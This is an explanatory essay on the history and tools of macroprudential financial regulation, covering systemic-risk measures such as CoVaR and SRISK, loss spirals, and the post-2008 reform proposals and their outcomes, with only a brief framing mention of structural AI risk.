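# Macroprudential regulation after 2008: how systemic-risk analysis became regulatory tools, and what carries over to AI

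## What macroprudential regulation is and why it had no tools before 2008

Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system as a whole working, while the older microprudential regulation aims to keep each firm safe. Macroprudential regulation addresses systemic risk, the risk that a large part of the financial system stops working and damages the wider economy. By the early 2000s, a small group of central bank economists had a fairly full account of this risk, but supervisors had almost no rules based on it. The rules came after the 2008 crisis: extra capital that banks build up in good times, lists of systemically important firms, regular stress tests and financial stability councils.

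People concerned with AI study this history because some AI harms, known as structural risks, would come from how many firms and systems act together and not from a fault in any one of them. Financial regulators turned an analysis of that kind of danger into working rules, and several researchers now propose similar rules for AI.

### A bank's balance sheet

Most of the tools act on how banks fund themselves. A bank might have £100 of assets, made up of £20 of government bonds, £40 of mortgages and £40 of loans to businesses. It has paid for them with £94 of deposits and other borrowing and £6 of capital, which is its shareholders' money. If business borrowers fail to repay £2, the assets shrink to £98. The bank still owes £94, so capital falls to £4 and the shareholders bear the whole loss, while depositors lose nothing. A loss of £7 would make the bank insolvent, because it would owe more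 than it owns.

A bank's capital is a source of funding, which the bank has already put into loans and bonds along with its depositors' money. The Bank of England primer *Bank capital and liquidity* (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013) warns against the common phrase "holding" capital, which makes it sound like cash in a safe. The strictest measure of capital is common equity tier 1 (CET1), mainly ordinary shares and retained profits, which absorbs losses before any other kind of funding.

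How much capital is enough depends on what the bank owns, since a government bond is less likely to go bad than a loan to a restaurant. Regulators therefore give each type of asset a risk weight. With weights chosen for illustration, the bank looks like this:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | £20 | 0% | £0 |
| Mortgages | £40 | 50% | £20 |
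| Business loans | £40 | 100% | £40 |
| Total | £100 | | £60 |

Its risk-weighted assets are £60, so its risk-weighted capital ratio is 6/60, or 10%. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total unweighted exposures, which is 6/100, or 6%.

The second ratio is there in case the risk weights are wrong. Suppose the mortgages turn out to be as risky as the business loans. Risk-weighted assets should then have been £80 and the first ratio 7.5%, so the bank was weaker than it looked. The leverage ratio is 6% either way because it doesn't use the weights. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) justifies keeping both ratios on the grounds that a leverage requirement protects against the errors that come with any attempt to measure risk.

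### Crockett's distinction

By 2000 the word "macroprudential" was about twenty years old, but people used it loosely. In September of that year Andrew Crockett, general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), defined it in a speech to an international conference of banking supervisors in Basel. Central banks own the BIS, which hosts their joint committees. Later BIS work kept the definition from the speech, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000).

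Crockett first distinguished microprudential from macroprudential supervision by their objectives. A microprudential supervisor tries to limit the chance that any single institution fails, chiefly to protect its depositors. A macroprudential supervisor tries to limit the cost of financial distress to the economy, and so focuses on simultaneous failures and on firms whose size makes their failure costly. He compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities, where the macroprudential supervisor watches the performance of the whole portfolio and the microprudential supervisor gives equal and separate attention to each security.

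Microprudential and macroprudential regulation can use the same instruments. A capital requirement is microprudential when it holds every bank to the same standard of safety. It becomes macroprudential when the authorities first set an acceptable probability of a systemic crisis and then derive each bank's requirement from it, requiring more capital from the banks whose failure would do the most harm.

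Supervisors had traditionally held that the financial system is stable as long as each institution in it is sound. Crockett thought this approach was too ambitious, since an occasional bank failure does little damage and preventing every failure weakens market discipline. He also thought it could achieve too little, for a reason given in the second part of his definition, on where risk comes from. A microprudential supervisor takes asset prices and the state of the economy as given, but Crockett held that they result in part from banks' collective behaviour. Economists call this kind of risk endogenous because it arises inside the system.

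After its £2 loss, the example bank has £4 of capital against £58 of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 6.9%. To get back to 10% without raising money from shareholders, it must cut risk-weighted assets to £40. It can do this by selling £18 of business loans, nearly half of what it has left, and using the proceeds to pay off debt. This is prudent for one bank, but suppose every bank has had the same loss and all sell at once, so that the loans sell for 5% less than their book value. The bank loses another £0.90 on the sale, which reduces its capital to £3.10 and leaves its ratio at 7.75%, so it has to sell again. Businesses that relied on those banks cannot renew their loans, and some default.

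This is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole. Crockett's examples were banks that deepen a recession by tightening lending, and banks that push falling prices down further by cutting their exposures. He admitted that this was awkward for his audience, since a supervisor would hardly tell one bank to keep lending freely to protect other banks' loans.

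Crockett's other main claim was that risk builds up during booms, as debt and asset prices climb together, and only materialises in recessions. The usual view was that risk rises in recessions and falls in booms. Near the peak of a boom, asset prices are high, lenders charge risky borrowers little extra, and banks set aside little for bad loans, so risk appears lowest when, with hindsight, it was greatest. He thought markets were fairly good at judging which of two borrowers was riskier but much worse at judging the level of risk in the whole system. If he was right, banks should build up buffers in the upswing, when capital is cheap, and draw them down in the slump. Crockett based his claim on the pattern shared by past crises and offered no statistical test.

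Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, developed the argument along two dimensions that economists and regulators have used since. The time dimension is how risk in the whole system changes over the years. Its central problem is procyclicality, the tendency of lending, leverage and measured risk to amplify booms and busts. The cross-sectional dimension is how risk is spread across firms at a given moment. One problem here is interconnectedness, the links between firms through which losses spread. Another is common exposures, where many firms face the same risk and lose money at the same time, even if they owe each other nothing.

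Borio, a BIS economist, put more weight on common exposures than most of the literature then did. He argued that the crises with large and lasting costs, in Japan, the Nordic countries, Latin America and East Asia, came mainly from shared exposure to an economic downturn. Economists tended instead to picture a crisis as one bank failing and bringing down its creditors. Borio accepted that this happens, and gave Herstatt in 1974 and Barings in 1995 as possible examples.

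Each dimension has its own policy. To counter procyclicality, banks build buffers in good times to use in bad ones. To address cross-sectional risk, supervisors set each firm's requirements according to how much it adds to the risk of the whole financial system.

### From the Cooke Committee to 2006

*The term "macroprudential"* (Clement, 2010) traces the word to the late 1970s, when central banks were worried about how fast international banks were lending to developing countries. It first appears in the minutes of a June 1979 meeting of the Cooke Committee, the forerunner of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. The chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, used it to mark the limit of the committee's work, where the problems of individual banks began to merge into those of the economy.

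A working party under Alexandre Lamfalussy, the BIS's economic adviser, took up the idea within months. Its members saw that each bank's lending could look sustainable while the total did not, and that banks relied too much on past performance to judge risk and underestimated the danger that funding would dry up. Their report used the new word seven times, but the governors left it out of their public statement of April 1980. The word first appeared in a published official document in 1986, in a report on derivatives and other financial innovations.

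*Tower of Contrarian Thinking* (Baker, 2020) draws on interviews and BIS archives to reconstruct what happened next, and mostly describes refusals. In October 1999 Crockett wrote to the chairman of the Basel Committee to ask whether capital rules might be making booms and busts worse. The committee was then preparing Basel II, a new capital standard that relied more heavily on banks' own estimates of risk. In March 2000 it sent a ten-page reply that played down the problem. The committee wrote that supervisors should generally reinforce the signals from banks' risk models, and that weak banks should be raising capital in a downturn. It argued that relaxing the rules for them would create moral hazard, meaning that banks would take more risk because they expected leniency.

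That was a serious objection, and the BIS's answer depended on banks building up buffers before they needed them. Knight (2006) argued in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* that a supervisor who lets banks run down a buffer is being lenient only if the buffer was too small to begin with. The approach could therefore work only if supervisors were willing to raise requirements during a boom.

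Crockett's speech of September 2000 was in effect a public reply to the committee, and a senior Federal Reserve official working on Basel II let the BIS know he disapproved. Academics at the London School of Economics supported the BIS in 2001, arguing that Basel II would leave banks with the least capital at the top of the cycle. But when Borio and his colleague William White presented the case at the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole conference, the economist Mark Gertler doubted that their warning indicators would predict reliably and blamed instability on poor regulation. The American central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke rejected using interest rates to restrain financial booms. According to Baker, the discussion hardly touched on procyclicality.

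### What the authorities lacked

White (2004), in the BIS speech *Making macroprudential concerns operational*, listed the obstacles to acting on the macroprudential idea. Malcolm Knight, who had succeeded Crockett, returned to them in a 2006 BIS speech and found that awareness had grown a great deal, but the use of policy tools had grown less.

Measurement was the first difficulty. The official indicators of the time mostly added up data on single firms, and White complained that they did not show how one firm's troubles would affect others. Banks' own stress tests had the same gap, since they rarely allowed for other large banks reacting to the same shock in the same way. BIS researchers had found that unusually fast growth in credit and asset prices tended to precede crises, an early step towards the formal measures that economists developed later. But Knight still called the performance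 of such tools too uneven, and asked whether an apparent imbalance that failed to unwind had never been an imbalance or was becoming more dangerous.

White saw that this kind of doubt discourages policymakers from acting, because the costs of tighter policy are easier to see than the benefits. He suggested that they aim to avoid the worst outcomes instead of weighing expected gains and losses, so that uncertainty about a possible crisis becomes a reason to act early.

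Most supervisors also had no legal power to adjust their requirements to protect the financial system as a whole. White pointed out, however, that loan-to-value limits, which cap the size of a loan relative to the property's value, and higher reserve requirements for banks had been very common in industrial countries 20 or 30 years earlier. In the 2000s, Hong Kong, South Korea and Thailand used loan-to-value limits, and India, Norway and Portugal raised capital requirements on property lending. Baker describes these measures as piecemeal and discretionary, and none of the major financial centres had a systematic regime.

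Spain came closest to a standing rule. Under ordinary accounting, a bank recorded a loan loss only once it had occurred, so its provisions, the sums it deducts from profit to cover bad loans, shrank in a boom. From 2000 the Bank of Spain made banks base their provisions on average losses over the whole cycle, an approach that became known as dynamic provisioning. In simplified form, a bank whose loans lose 1% in an average year but only 0.3% in a boom year would put the other 0.7% into a fund and draw on it when losses rose above 1%. Accountants and tax authorities were wary of such forward-looking rules. Peru and Colombia adopted their own versions, but only in the late 2000s.

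The scheme went through a full boom and bust. Borio (2010), in *Implementing a macroprudential framework*, judged that it had made Spanish banks more resilient but had done little to restrain the credit boom. Jimenez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers, and credit supply*, compared banks that the rules affected to different degrees. In bad times, one extra percentage point of buffer increased credit to firms by 9 percentage points, firms' employment by 6 and their chance of survival by 1. They also found that credit could get around the rules through lenders outside them and banks they affected less, which may be why the rules' effect on individual banks hardly showed in the boom as a whole.

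Outside Spain, it was often unclear who was responsible for macroprudential regulation. Central banks were responsible for controlling inflation, and supervisors for keeping individual firms sound and protecting depositors. Most supervisors had trained as lawyers or accountants and had little practice in thinking about the economy. White feared that each agency would see a problem coming and leave it to another, so he proposed national committees to prevent this. An international committee, the Financial Stability Forum, had existed since 1999, but it had no powers of its own.

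Nobody outside these institutions was asking for the change either. Measures that restrain a boom reduce the profits of people who benefit from it, and White expected lobbyists to insist that this time was different. Knight compared the task to spoiling a party. Baker reports that the Bank of England's financial stability team was developing similar ideas in the mid-2000s but chose not to publish them because it saw so little interest in them inside or outside the Bank.

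The crisis of 2007 and 2008 created the demand for macroprudential tools. American house prices had begun to fall in 2006, and banks and funds in the United States and Europe turned out to own large amounts of securities backed by the same kinds of mortgage. From August 2007, lenders who could not tell which firms were exposed stopped renewing short-term loans. Firms sold assets to raise cash, which pushed down prices and caused losses for others who held the same assets. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, credit markets worldwide stopped working normally, and governments put very large amounts of public money into banks. In April 2008 the Financial Stability Forum had still recommended mainly better disclosure and risk management by firms. By February 2009 a working group of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, was calling for supervisors to have macroprudential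 tools.

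## How economists measured systemic risk

Crockett and Borio had described how losses spread through a financial system, but regulators writing rules also needed to know how large the effect was and which firms contributed most. Economists modelled how losses spread through falling prices and debts between banks. After 2008 they also built measures that use share prices to estimate how much each firm adds to systemic risk.

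### Loss spirals

A bank with £100 of assets and £5 of capital has leverage, here meaning assets divided by capital, of 20. If the price of its assets falls by 1%, it has £99 of assets and still owes £95, so its capital is £4 and its leverage has risen to about 25. To return to 20 after this £1 loss, it can own only £80 of assets, so it sells £19 and uses the money to repay debt. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) works through the case of a bank with leverage of 10, which would sell £9 after the same 1% fall.

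Now suppose that many such banks sell together, and that each round of sales lowers the price by another 1%:

| Round | Assets after a 1% price fall | Capital | Sales needed | Assets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £99.00 | £4.00 | £19.00 | £80.00 |
| 2 | £79.20 | £3.20 | £15.20 | £64.00 |
| 3 | £63.36 | £2.56 | £12.16 | £51.20 |

After three small price falls, each bank has lost almost half its capital and sold almost half its assets. Economists call this a loss spiral. It dies out if other buyers step in and make each price fall smaller than the last, and it speeds up if they don't.

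The example assumes that banks aim for constant leverage. Adrian and Shin checked this against American data from 1963 to 2006. Commercial banks behaved roughly as in the example. Households mostly did nothing when their homes rose in value, so their leverage fell. Securities dealers, including the big Wall Street investment banks, increased their leverage as their assets grew and cut it as their assets shrank, so in a downturn a dealer would sell more than the £19 in the example.

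A loss spiral can happen even when firms owe each other nothing. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009), better known as the Geneva Report, gives the example of European life insurers in the summer of 2002. British insurers had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices, and this microprudential rule helped to drive a spiral. As the market dropped, insurers close to the limit sold shares to reduce their exposure, which pushed prices lower and brought the insurers even closer to the limit. Regulators in the affected countries suspended their solvency tests for several weeks.

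### Margin spirals

Lenders can make the sales larger. Many dealers and funds borrow short-term against the securities they own, and the lender advances a little less than the securities are worth. The borrower must cover the difference, called the haircut or margin, with its own capital. With a 5% haircut, £5 of capital supports £100 of securities, so the maximum leverage is 20.

Suppose lenders respond to the first 1% price fall by raising the haircut to 6%. The bank's remaining £4 of capital now supports only about £67 of assets, so it must sell £32 instead of £19. An increase in haircuts does the most damage when they start low. Raising them from 2% to 4% halves the maximum leverage, from 50 to 25, while raising them from 20% to 21% barely changes it.

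Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* explains why lenders would raise haircuts at the worst moment. A lender who sees a price fall often cannot tell whether the asset has become less valuable or buyers are just short of money. Because large price moves tend to follow other large moves, the lender expects more of them and asks for more protection. If lenders knew the fall was temporary, they could lower haircuts because the price would probably recover, and their lending would then steady the market. In the model, a small loss can be enough to shift a market from easy trading and low haircuts to scarce buyers and high haircuts.

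In October 1987, the margin on one American share-index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also compare the several hundred billion dollars lost on subprime mortgages in 2007 and 2008 with stock market losses of more than $8 trillion. The gap may partly reflect the spirals, but it doesn't measure their effect, because share prices also fell as investors came to expect a recession.

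### Contagion through debts between banks

Losses also spread through what banks owe each other. In Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale's 2000 model, banks in four regions keep deposits with one another, so that a bank facing heavy withdrawals can draw on the rest. This works if withdrawals are heavy in one region and light in another, but if total withdrawals exceed the cash in the whole system, a bank may fail. The failure causes only a small loss at each of the other banks if they all have deposits with one another, but if each bank has deposits with only one neighbour, the bank with deposits in the failed one takes a large loss and may fail too.

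Working out who fails is harder than it sounds, because what bank A can pay may depend on what bank B pays it, and the reverse. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe solved this problem in 2001 with one rule for every bank:

*payment = the smaller of (what the bank owes) and (its outside assets + what other banks pay it)*

Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments between banks always exists. To find it, an analyst assumes that every bank pays in full, identifies the banks that could not do so, reduces their payments, and repeats the calculation until no more banks fail.

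Allen and Gale's result seemed to favour dense links. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in 2015 that this depends on the size of the shock. Suppose that bank A has borrowed £24 from other banks, and that there are four possible lenders with £5 of capital each:

| | A fails to repay £8 | A fails to repay all £24 |
|---|---|---|
| A borrowed only from bank B | B fails | B fails |
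| A borrowed £6 from each of the four | Each loses £2 and none fails | Each loses £6 and all four fail |

Dense links protect the lenders as long as the loss is smaller than their combined capital of £20. If the loss is larger, the links bring down banks that would otherwise have been unaffected.

Brunnermeier and colleagues doubted that chains of default mattered much in practice. Central banks had run many simulations of them and found significant contagion only after implausibly large shocks. They argued that this was because banks in the simulations wait passively for the next default. A real bank that has lost money cuts its lending, including to other banks, which amounts to a run on any borrower with no other source of funds. They thought that Northern Rock, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had arguably suffered such runs.

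They also borrowed an example from the economist Martin Hellwig in which every bank looks safe. A customer deposits money she can withdraw at any time. The first bank lends it to a second for one week, the second lends it to a third for two weeks, and so on, until the fifty-second bank lends it to a company for a year. Each bank lends for only a week longer than it borrows, yet money the customer can withdraw today is funding a one-year loan.

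### CoVaR

Models of debts between banks need data on who owes what to whom, which outsiders rarely have. Share prices are public and change daily, so several groups of economists tried to infer the same information from them.

Banks already measured their own risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm exceeds only rarely. If a bank's weekly 99% VaR is 12%, its shares lose more than 12% in one week out of a hundred. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, took the VaR of the whole financial system and asked how much worse it gets when one particular bank is in trouble:

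*ΔCoVaR = (the system's VaR when the bank's loss equals its own VaR) − (the system's VaR when the bank has a median week)*

If the system's VaR is 6% in the bank's median weeks and 10% in its very bad ones, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 4 percentage points. Multiplying this by the bank's size allows comparisons between large and small firms. Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated the measure for 1,823 listed American financial firms between 1971 and 2013, using quantile regression, which fits a line to the worst outcomes instead of the average ones. A firm's own VaR was a poor guide to its ΔCoVaR, so a supervisor who looked only at firms' own risk would miss much of the risk to the system.

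ΔCoVaR measures how closely losses move together, but not why. A high figure may mean that a bank's troubles hurt other firms, or that they all own the same assets. This is sometimes an advantage. If a large bank split into ten identical small ones, each would have the same percentage ΔCoVaR as the original, which makes sense because all ten would get into trouble together.

Timing is a bigger problem. Crockett's point that risk builds up in calm times is now known as the volatility paradox. Because of it, a measure based on current price movements is low when a warning would be most useful. Adrian and Brunnermeier so built a forward-looking version, which predicts a firm's future ΔCoVaR from its size, leverage, reliance on short-term funding and market conditions. The version estimated with data through 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the differences between firms in the crisis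 that followed.

### SRISK

SRISK is an estimate of how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. Engle, Acharya and Richardson, in *Capital Shortfall*, presented it as similar in concept to the stress tests that regulators run, but based on public information. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, give the formula:

*SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − LRMES)*

D is the firm's debt, W is the market value of its shares, and k is the share of its assets that the firm should fund with capital, set at 8%. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the percentage the firm's shares would be expected to fall in the crisis.

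A hypothetical bank has debts of £94 billion and shares worth £10 billion, which would be expected to lose half their value in a crisis. Its SRISK is 0.08 × 94 − 0.92 × 10 × 0.5 = 7.52 − 4.60, or £2.92 billion. A direct calculation gives the same answer. After the crisis, the bank would have £5 billion of capital at market value and £99 billion of assets. It would need capital equal to 8% of those assets, or £7.92 billion, so it would be £2.92 billion short.

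The sum of all firms' shortfalls estimates what a government would have to spend to rescue them. Firms with a surplus count as zero, because their spare capital is unlikely to reach the others in a crisis. When Brownlees and Engle applied the formula to American data, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers already ranked near the top in early 2005. But they developed the method after the crisis, so its success on that one episode is weak evidence that it would work on the next.

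### How well the measures predicted distress

In *Back to the Future*, Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues (2018) gave the measures a harder test by applying them to a period they weren't designed for. They collected share prices and balance sheets for New York banks from 1866 to 1933, which covers eight financial panics. Before federal deposit insurance, people withdrew money from the banks they thought most likely to fail, so deposit withdrawals show which banks were in trouble.

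CoVaR and SRISK helped identify those banks up to six months before a panic, even after allowing for size, leverage and ordinary measures of risk. They were much less useful for predicting when a panic would start. Changes in their totals across all banks gave only a weak signal one to three months ahead, and during economic expansions the measures had little or no predictive power. SRISK's estimates of the size of the shortfalls were also generally inaccurate, except in the Great Depression.

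In *Systemic Risk Measures*, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024) ran a longer test of measures that two of them had helped create. One part of the test covers 1,131 American banks from 1959 to 2023, of which 51 failed or needed official assistance. They scored each measure by how well it separated banks that would fail within a year from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. SRISK, divided by the bank's market value, scored 0.911. Market leverage, which needs only a bank's debts and its share price, scored 0.887, and the accounting ratio of capital to assets scored 0.815. Most of SRISK's success therefore came from the leverage in its formula, and the stock market model added little. In the version published in 2025, they concluded that the measures are better at ranking firms in a period of stress than at predicting outcomes for the whole system.

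Which firms look dangerous also depends on the measure. Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK rankings usually had only a modest positive correlation with rankings by other measures. A regulator deciding whether to concentrate on banks or nonbanks would get opposite answers from SRISK and ΔCoVaR. In the longer study by Acharya and colleagues, ΔCoVaR was higher on average for nonbanks, such as insurers and brokers, while SRISK was higher for banks, because banks have more debt.

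Some of this disagreement arises because economists ask different questions. A venture capital firm may do badly whenever the financial system does, even though its failure would hardly affect anyone else. Adrian and Brunnermeier use this example to warn against treating a firm's exposure to a crisis as evidence that it would cause one.

### Why regulators chose simpler indicators

Regulators mostly did not use these measures in their binding rules. They used the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares private credit with its long-run trend, to decide when banks should build up extra capital. They decided which global banks needed more capital using a score based on balance-sheet data such as size and debts to other financial firms. When the Basel Committee adopted the score in 2011, it judged that models of systemic importance were at an early stage and their results not yet robust. In 2015, Freixas,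 Laeven and Peydró still described the measurement of systemic risk as in its "infancy" in *Systemic risk, crises, and macroprudential regulation*.

A regulator who imposes extra costs on a named firm must also be able to defend the decision, possibly in court. A bank can check a score calculated from its own reported figures, but its lawyers could dispute each choice behind a statistical model's estimate. Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK's rankings changed little under reasonable alternative settings, but a capital requirement depends on the size of the shortfall as well as the bank's rank. For the invented bank, raising k from 8% to 10% increases the shortfall from £2.9 billion to £4.9 billion.

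Another obstacle is that the usual versions of SRISK and CoVaR require share prices, so they cannot be calculated for firms without listed shares, such as mutually owned banks or private hedge funds. For listed firms, the figures can change every day, and banks cannot plan their capital around a requirement that moves with the stock market. Such a requirement would also be procyclical, tending to rise in a slump.

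In a boom, capital requirements based on the same measures would be too low. If the invented bank's shares doubled in value to £20 billion, and calm markets reduced the expected crisis loss from 50% to 40%, its SRISK would fall from a shortfall of £2.9 billion to a surplus of £3.5 billion, even though its debts were unchanged. Acharya and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where average SRISK was negative in the late 1990s and early 2000s because high share prices made leverage look low. A rule based on SRISK would have let banks borrow more in those years.

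Adrian and Brunnermeier themselves advised against using ΔCoVaR as an explicit target for regulators or as a basis for taxes on risky firms. Acharya and colleagues recommended market-based measures to complement official stress tests, whose results depend on risk weights and on the scenario supervisors choose.

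## The reform reports of 2009 and 2010 and what became of their proposals

Between late 2008 and mid-2010, while economists were still working out how to measure systemic risk, at least eight groups of officials, former officials and academics published plans for reforming financial regulation. Most accepted the diagnosis that Crockett and Borio had offered years earlier, but they disagreed about what regulators should do. Only some of their proposals became rules.

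### The Geneva Report

The Geneva Report had the most fully developed plan. Its five authors included Brunnermeier; Crockett, who had moved to JPMorgan Chase; and Charles Goodhart, a former adviser at the Bank of England. They rejected the popular view that gaps in regulation had caused the crisis, since the firms at its centre were heavily regulated banks in well-regulated countries. They reckoned it was closer to the hundredth banking crisis than the first, so they wanted different rules more than additional ones.

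The reports justified special rules for banks by comparing them with car makers. When a car maker goes bankrupt, its rivals gain customers, but when a bank does, its rivals may get into trouble too. Because a bank does not pay for this damage to others, it takes too much risk when left to itself.

Their main proposal kept the requirement in Basel II and multiplied it by two factors:

*required capital = Basel II requirement × credit growth factor × maturity mismatch factor*

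The first factor would rise when bank lending grew faster than the economy could sustain. *Macro-Prudential Regulation* (Persaud, 2009), a separate commentary by one of the five authors, gives an example. A committee of central bankers and regulators decides that annual growth of 7.5% to 12.5% in bank assets is consistent with the inflation target. If a bank's assets grow by 25%, twice the upper limit, its minimum capital requirement might double from 8% to 16% of risk-weighted assets. A bank growing by less than 7.5% could have a factor below one, which would lower its requirement in a slump.

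The second factor would depend on how much sooner a bank must repay its lenders than it can turn its assets into cash. Brunnermeier and colleagues measured an asset's maturity as the shorter of its remaining life and the time needed to sell it in a stressed market without a large discount. A bond that the central bank accepts as collateral would count as less than a day, and a twenty-year mortgage might count as two years. A bank that funded the mortgage with two-year deposits would have no mismatch, while one that borrowed overnight would have a mismatch of two years. They suggested a factor between 0.5 and 2, and a mismatch of about six months would leave the requirement unchanged.

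The example bank has £60 of risk-weighted assets and £6 of capital, more than the £4.80 it needs to meet an 8% minimum. If it had grown by 25% in a year and relied on overnight borrowing, both factors would be about two. Its minimum would rise to about 32%, or £19.20, leaving it £13.20 short. A bank that knew the formula in advance would have a strong reason to grow more slowly and borrow for longer.

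Critics objected that multiplying two uncertain numbers compounds the errors in both. Brunnermeier and colleagues replied that the errors would probably offset each other, because mismatches tend to be widest at the top of a boom, when risk weights understate risk the most. They accepted that their way of estimating the second factor looked ad hoc.

They also considered taxing banks for the risk they create. They thought managers would notice a tax because it comes straight out of profits, and that it would not stifle competition as a cap on borrowing can. They chose capital requirements anyway, because they expected "huge political economy obstacles" to anything else.

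### Mark-to-funding

The second large proposal concerned accounting. Under mark-to-market rules, a bank values assets at today's market price, so a panic can make it look insolvent while its borrowers are still paying. Suppose two banks own identical mortgage securities. The expected payments are worth £100 in today's money, but in the panic the securities would sell for only £70. Bank A funded its securities with a loan that lasts as long as they do, so it can wait for the payments. Bank B has to renew its loan next month and may be forced to sell.

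Valuing the securities at £70 makes bank A look weaker than it is, and valuing them at £100 makes bank B look stronger than it is. Under "mark-to-funding", bank A would use £100 and bank B a figure close to £70. A bank whose funding lasted half as long as the securities would use the average, £85.

The practical difficulty is that a bank combines all its borrowings, so nobody can tell which loan paid for which asset. Brunnermeier and colleagues would have let a bank assign particular borrowings to particular assets, as already happens with covered bonds, which are backed by a specified pool of loans. An outside valuer would check the figures, and the bank would also publish a balance sheet at market prices. They conceded that most banks borrow short-term and would get little relief. But firms with long-term funding could buy cheap assets in a panic without reporting every further price fall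 as a loss, and their purchases would slow a loss spiral.

### Who should face the rules, and who should apply them

Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted to classify firms by the harm they could do to others, whatever their legal form. Some firms are so large or so closely connected that no government would let them fail. Others, such as hedge funds, can be "systemic as part of a herd". One fund's failure may matter little, but many funds selling together can start a loss spiral. The five agreed that such funds needed some limits on leverage and mismatch, but disagreed on whether regulators should also supervise the safety of each fund.

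They first wanted regulators to publish their lists of individually systemic firms, but changed their minds, partly because a firm on the list might expect a rescue and take more risk. International regulators have nonetheless published a list of systemic global banks every year since 2011.

The report also called for rules fixed in advance. Supervisors could have raised requirements before the crisis under the discretionary part of Basel II, but they had not. Like White, its authors expected supervisors with a choice to put off acting in a boom. For the same reason, the report proposed a ladder of penalties for banks short of capital. A bank one percentage point below its target would get closer supervision. At two points it could pay no dividends, at three its chief executive and directors could receive no bonuses, and at four it would have two months to find new capital or close.

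Finally, they thought governments should choose the instruments before redesigning the institutions. Central banks had often been responsible for financial stability with no tool for it except the interest rate. Under the plan, central banks would operate the macroprudential instruments and a separate agency would supervise individual firms.

### The other reports

Adair Turner, chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), reached similar conclusions about capital in the FSA's *Turner Review* (2009). He also proposed a leverage limit that did not use risk weights, a "core funding ratio" to restrain short-term borrowing, and an "Economic Cycle Reserve" to show possible future losses in banks' published accounts. He left open whether regulators should cap mortgages relative to property values or incomes, whereas Brunnermeier and colleagues suggested a cap of perhaps 90% of the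 property's value.

The Financial Stability Forum published its report on procyclicality in April 2009. It recommended capital buffers that banks could run down in bad times, and asked accounting bodies to consider ways of recognising loan losses earlier.

The European Commission sought advice from a group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *The High-Level Group on Financial Supervision in the EU Report* (de Larosière, Balcerowicz and colleagues, 2009) proposed a European Systemic Risk Council led by the European Central Bank (ECB). The Insurance Journal (2009) reported that the ECB's president and board members had lobbied hard for such a role. The group did not want the ECB to supervise individual banks, fearing that this would distract it from monetary policy and expose it to political pressure.

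One member of that group, the former ECB chief economist Otmar Issing, also chaired a committee advising the German government. In *New Financial Order*, Issing, Asmussen and colleagues (2009) proposed a "Risk Map", a worldwide database of what large financial firms owe one another. Under a fixed rule, the data would then trigger measures such as higher capital requirements.

The Group of Thirty, a private body of senior financiers, central bankers and academics, published its reform report in January 2009. Its steering committee, led by the former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, wanted to restrict large banks' trading for their own profit.

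Academics without an official brief proposed less familiar instruments. The Squam Lake group, fifteen economists who first met in late 2008, recommended bank debt that turns into shares in a crisis, which would give the bank new capital without public money. A group at New York University's Stern School of Business, led by Viral Acharya and Matthew Richardson, proposed taxing each firm according to its expected contribution to a system-wide capital shortage.

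To help set the price, the Stern group suggested mandatory insurance against a firm's losses in a general crisis. The payout would go to the authorities, not the firm. Private insurers would take a small share of the risk, and the government would take the rest at the price the insurers set. Brunnermeier and colleagues saw the appeal of a market price, but doubted that markets looked far enough ahead to get it right. They also doubted that private insurers could pay in a severe crisis, since the insurance company AIG had just needed a public rescue.

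### What became of the proposals

Most of the resulting rules came through Basel III, the new capital standard that the Basel Committee published in December 2010, and the American Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Britain and the European Union passed their own laws, partly to put Basel III into effect.

| Diagnosis | Proposed lever | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Banks lend too much in booms | Capital requirements that rise with credit growth | Basel III: countercyclical capital buffer |
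| Short-term borrowing funds long-term assets | Extra capital for maturity mismatch, or a core funding ratio | Basel III: separate liquidity and stable funding ratios, with no capital multiplier |
| Risk weights can be wrong | A limit on total leverage | Basel III: leverage ratio of at least 3% |
| Nobody is responsible for the whole system | A systemic risk council | EU regulation of 2010 (ESRB), Dodd-Frank (FSOC), UK Financial Services Act 2012 (FPC) |
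| Large banks gamble on their own account | Restrictions on such trading | Dodd-Frank: the "Volcker rule" |
| Failing banks cannot raise capital | Debt that converts into shares | Basel III: some bank debt must convert or lose its value if the bank is failing |
| Market prices force needless sales | Mark-to-funding accounting | Failed: accounting bodies did not take it up |
| Firms do not pay for the risk they create | A tax on systemic risk | Failed as a common standard: a few countries introduced simpler bank levies |
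| Governments pay for shortfalls in a crisis | Mandatory capital insurance | Failed: no major jurisdiction introduced it |

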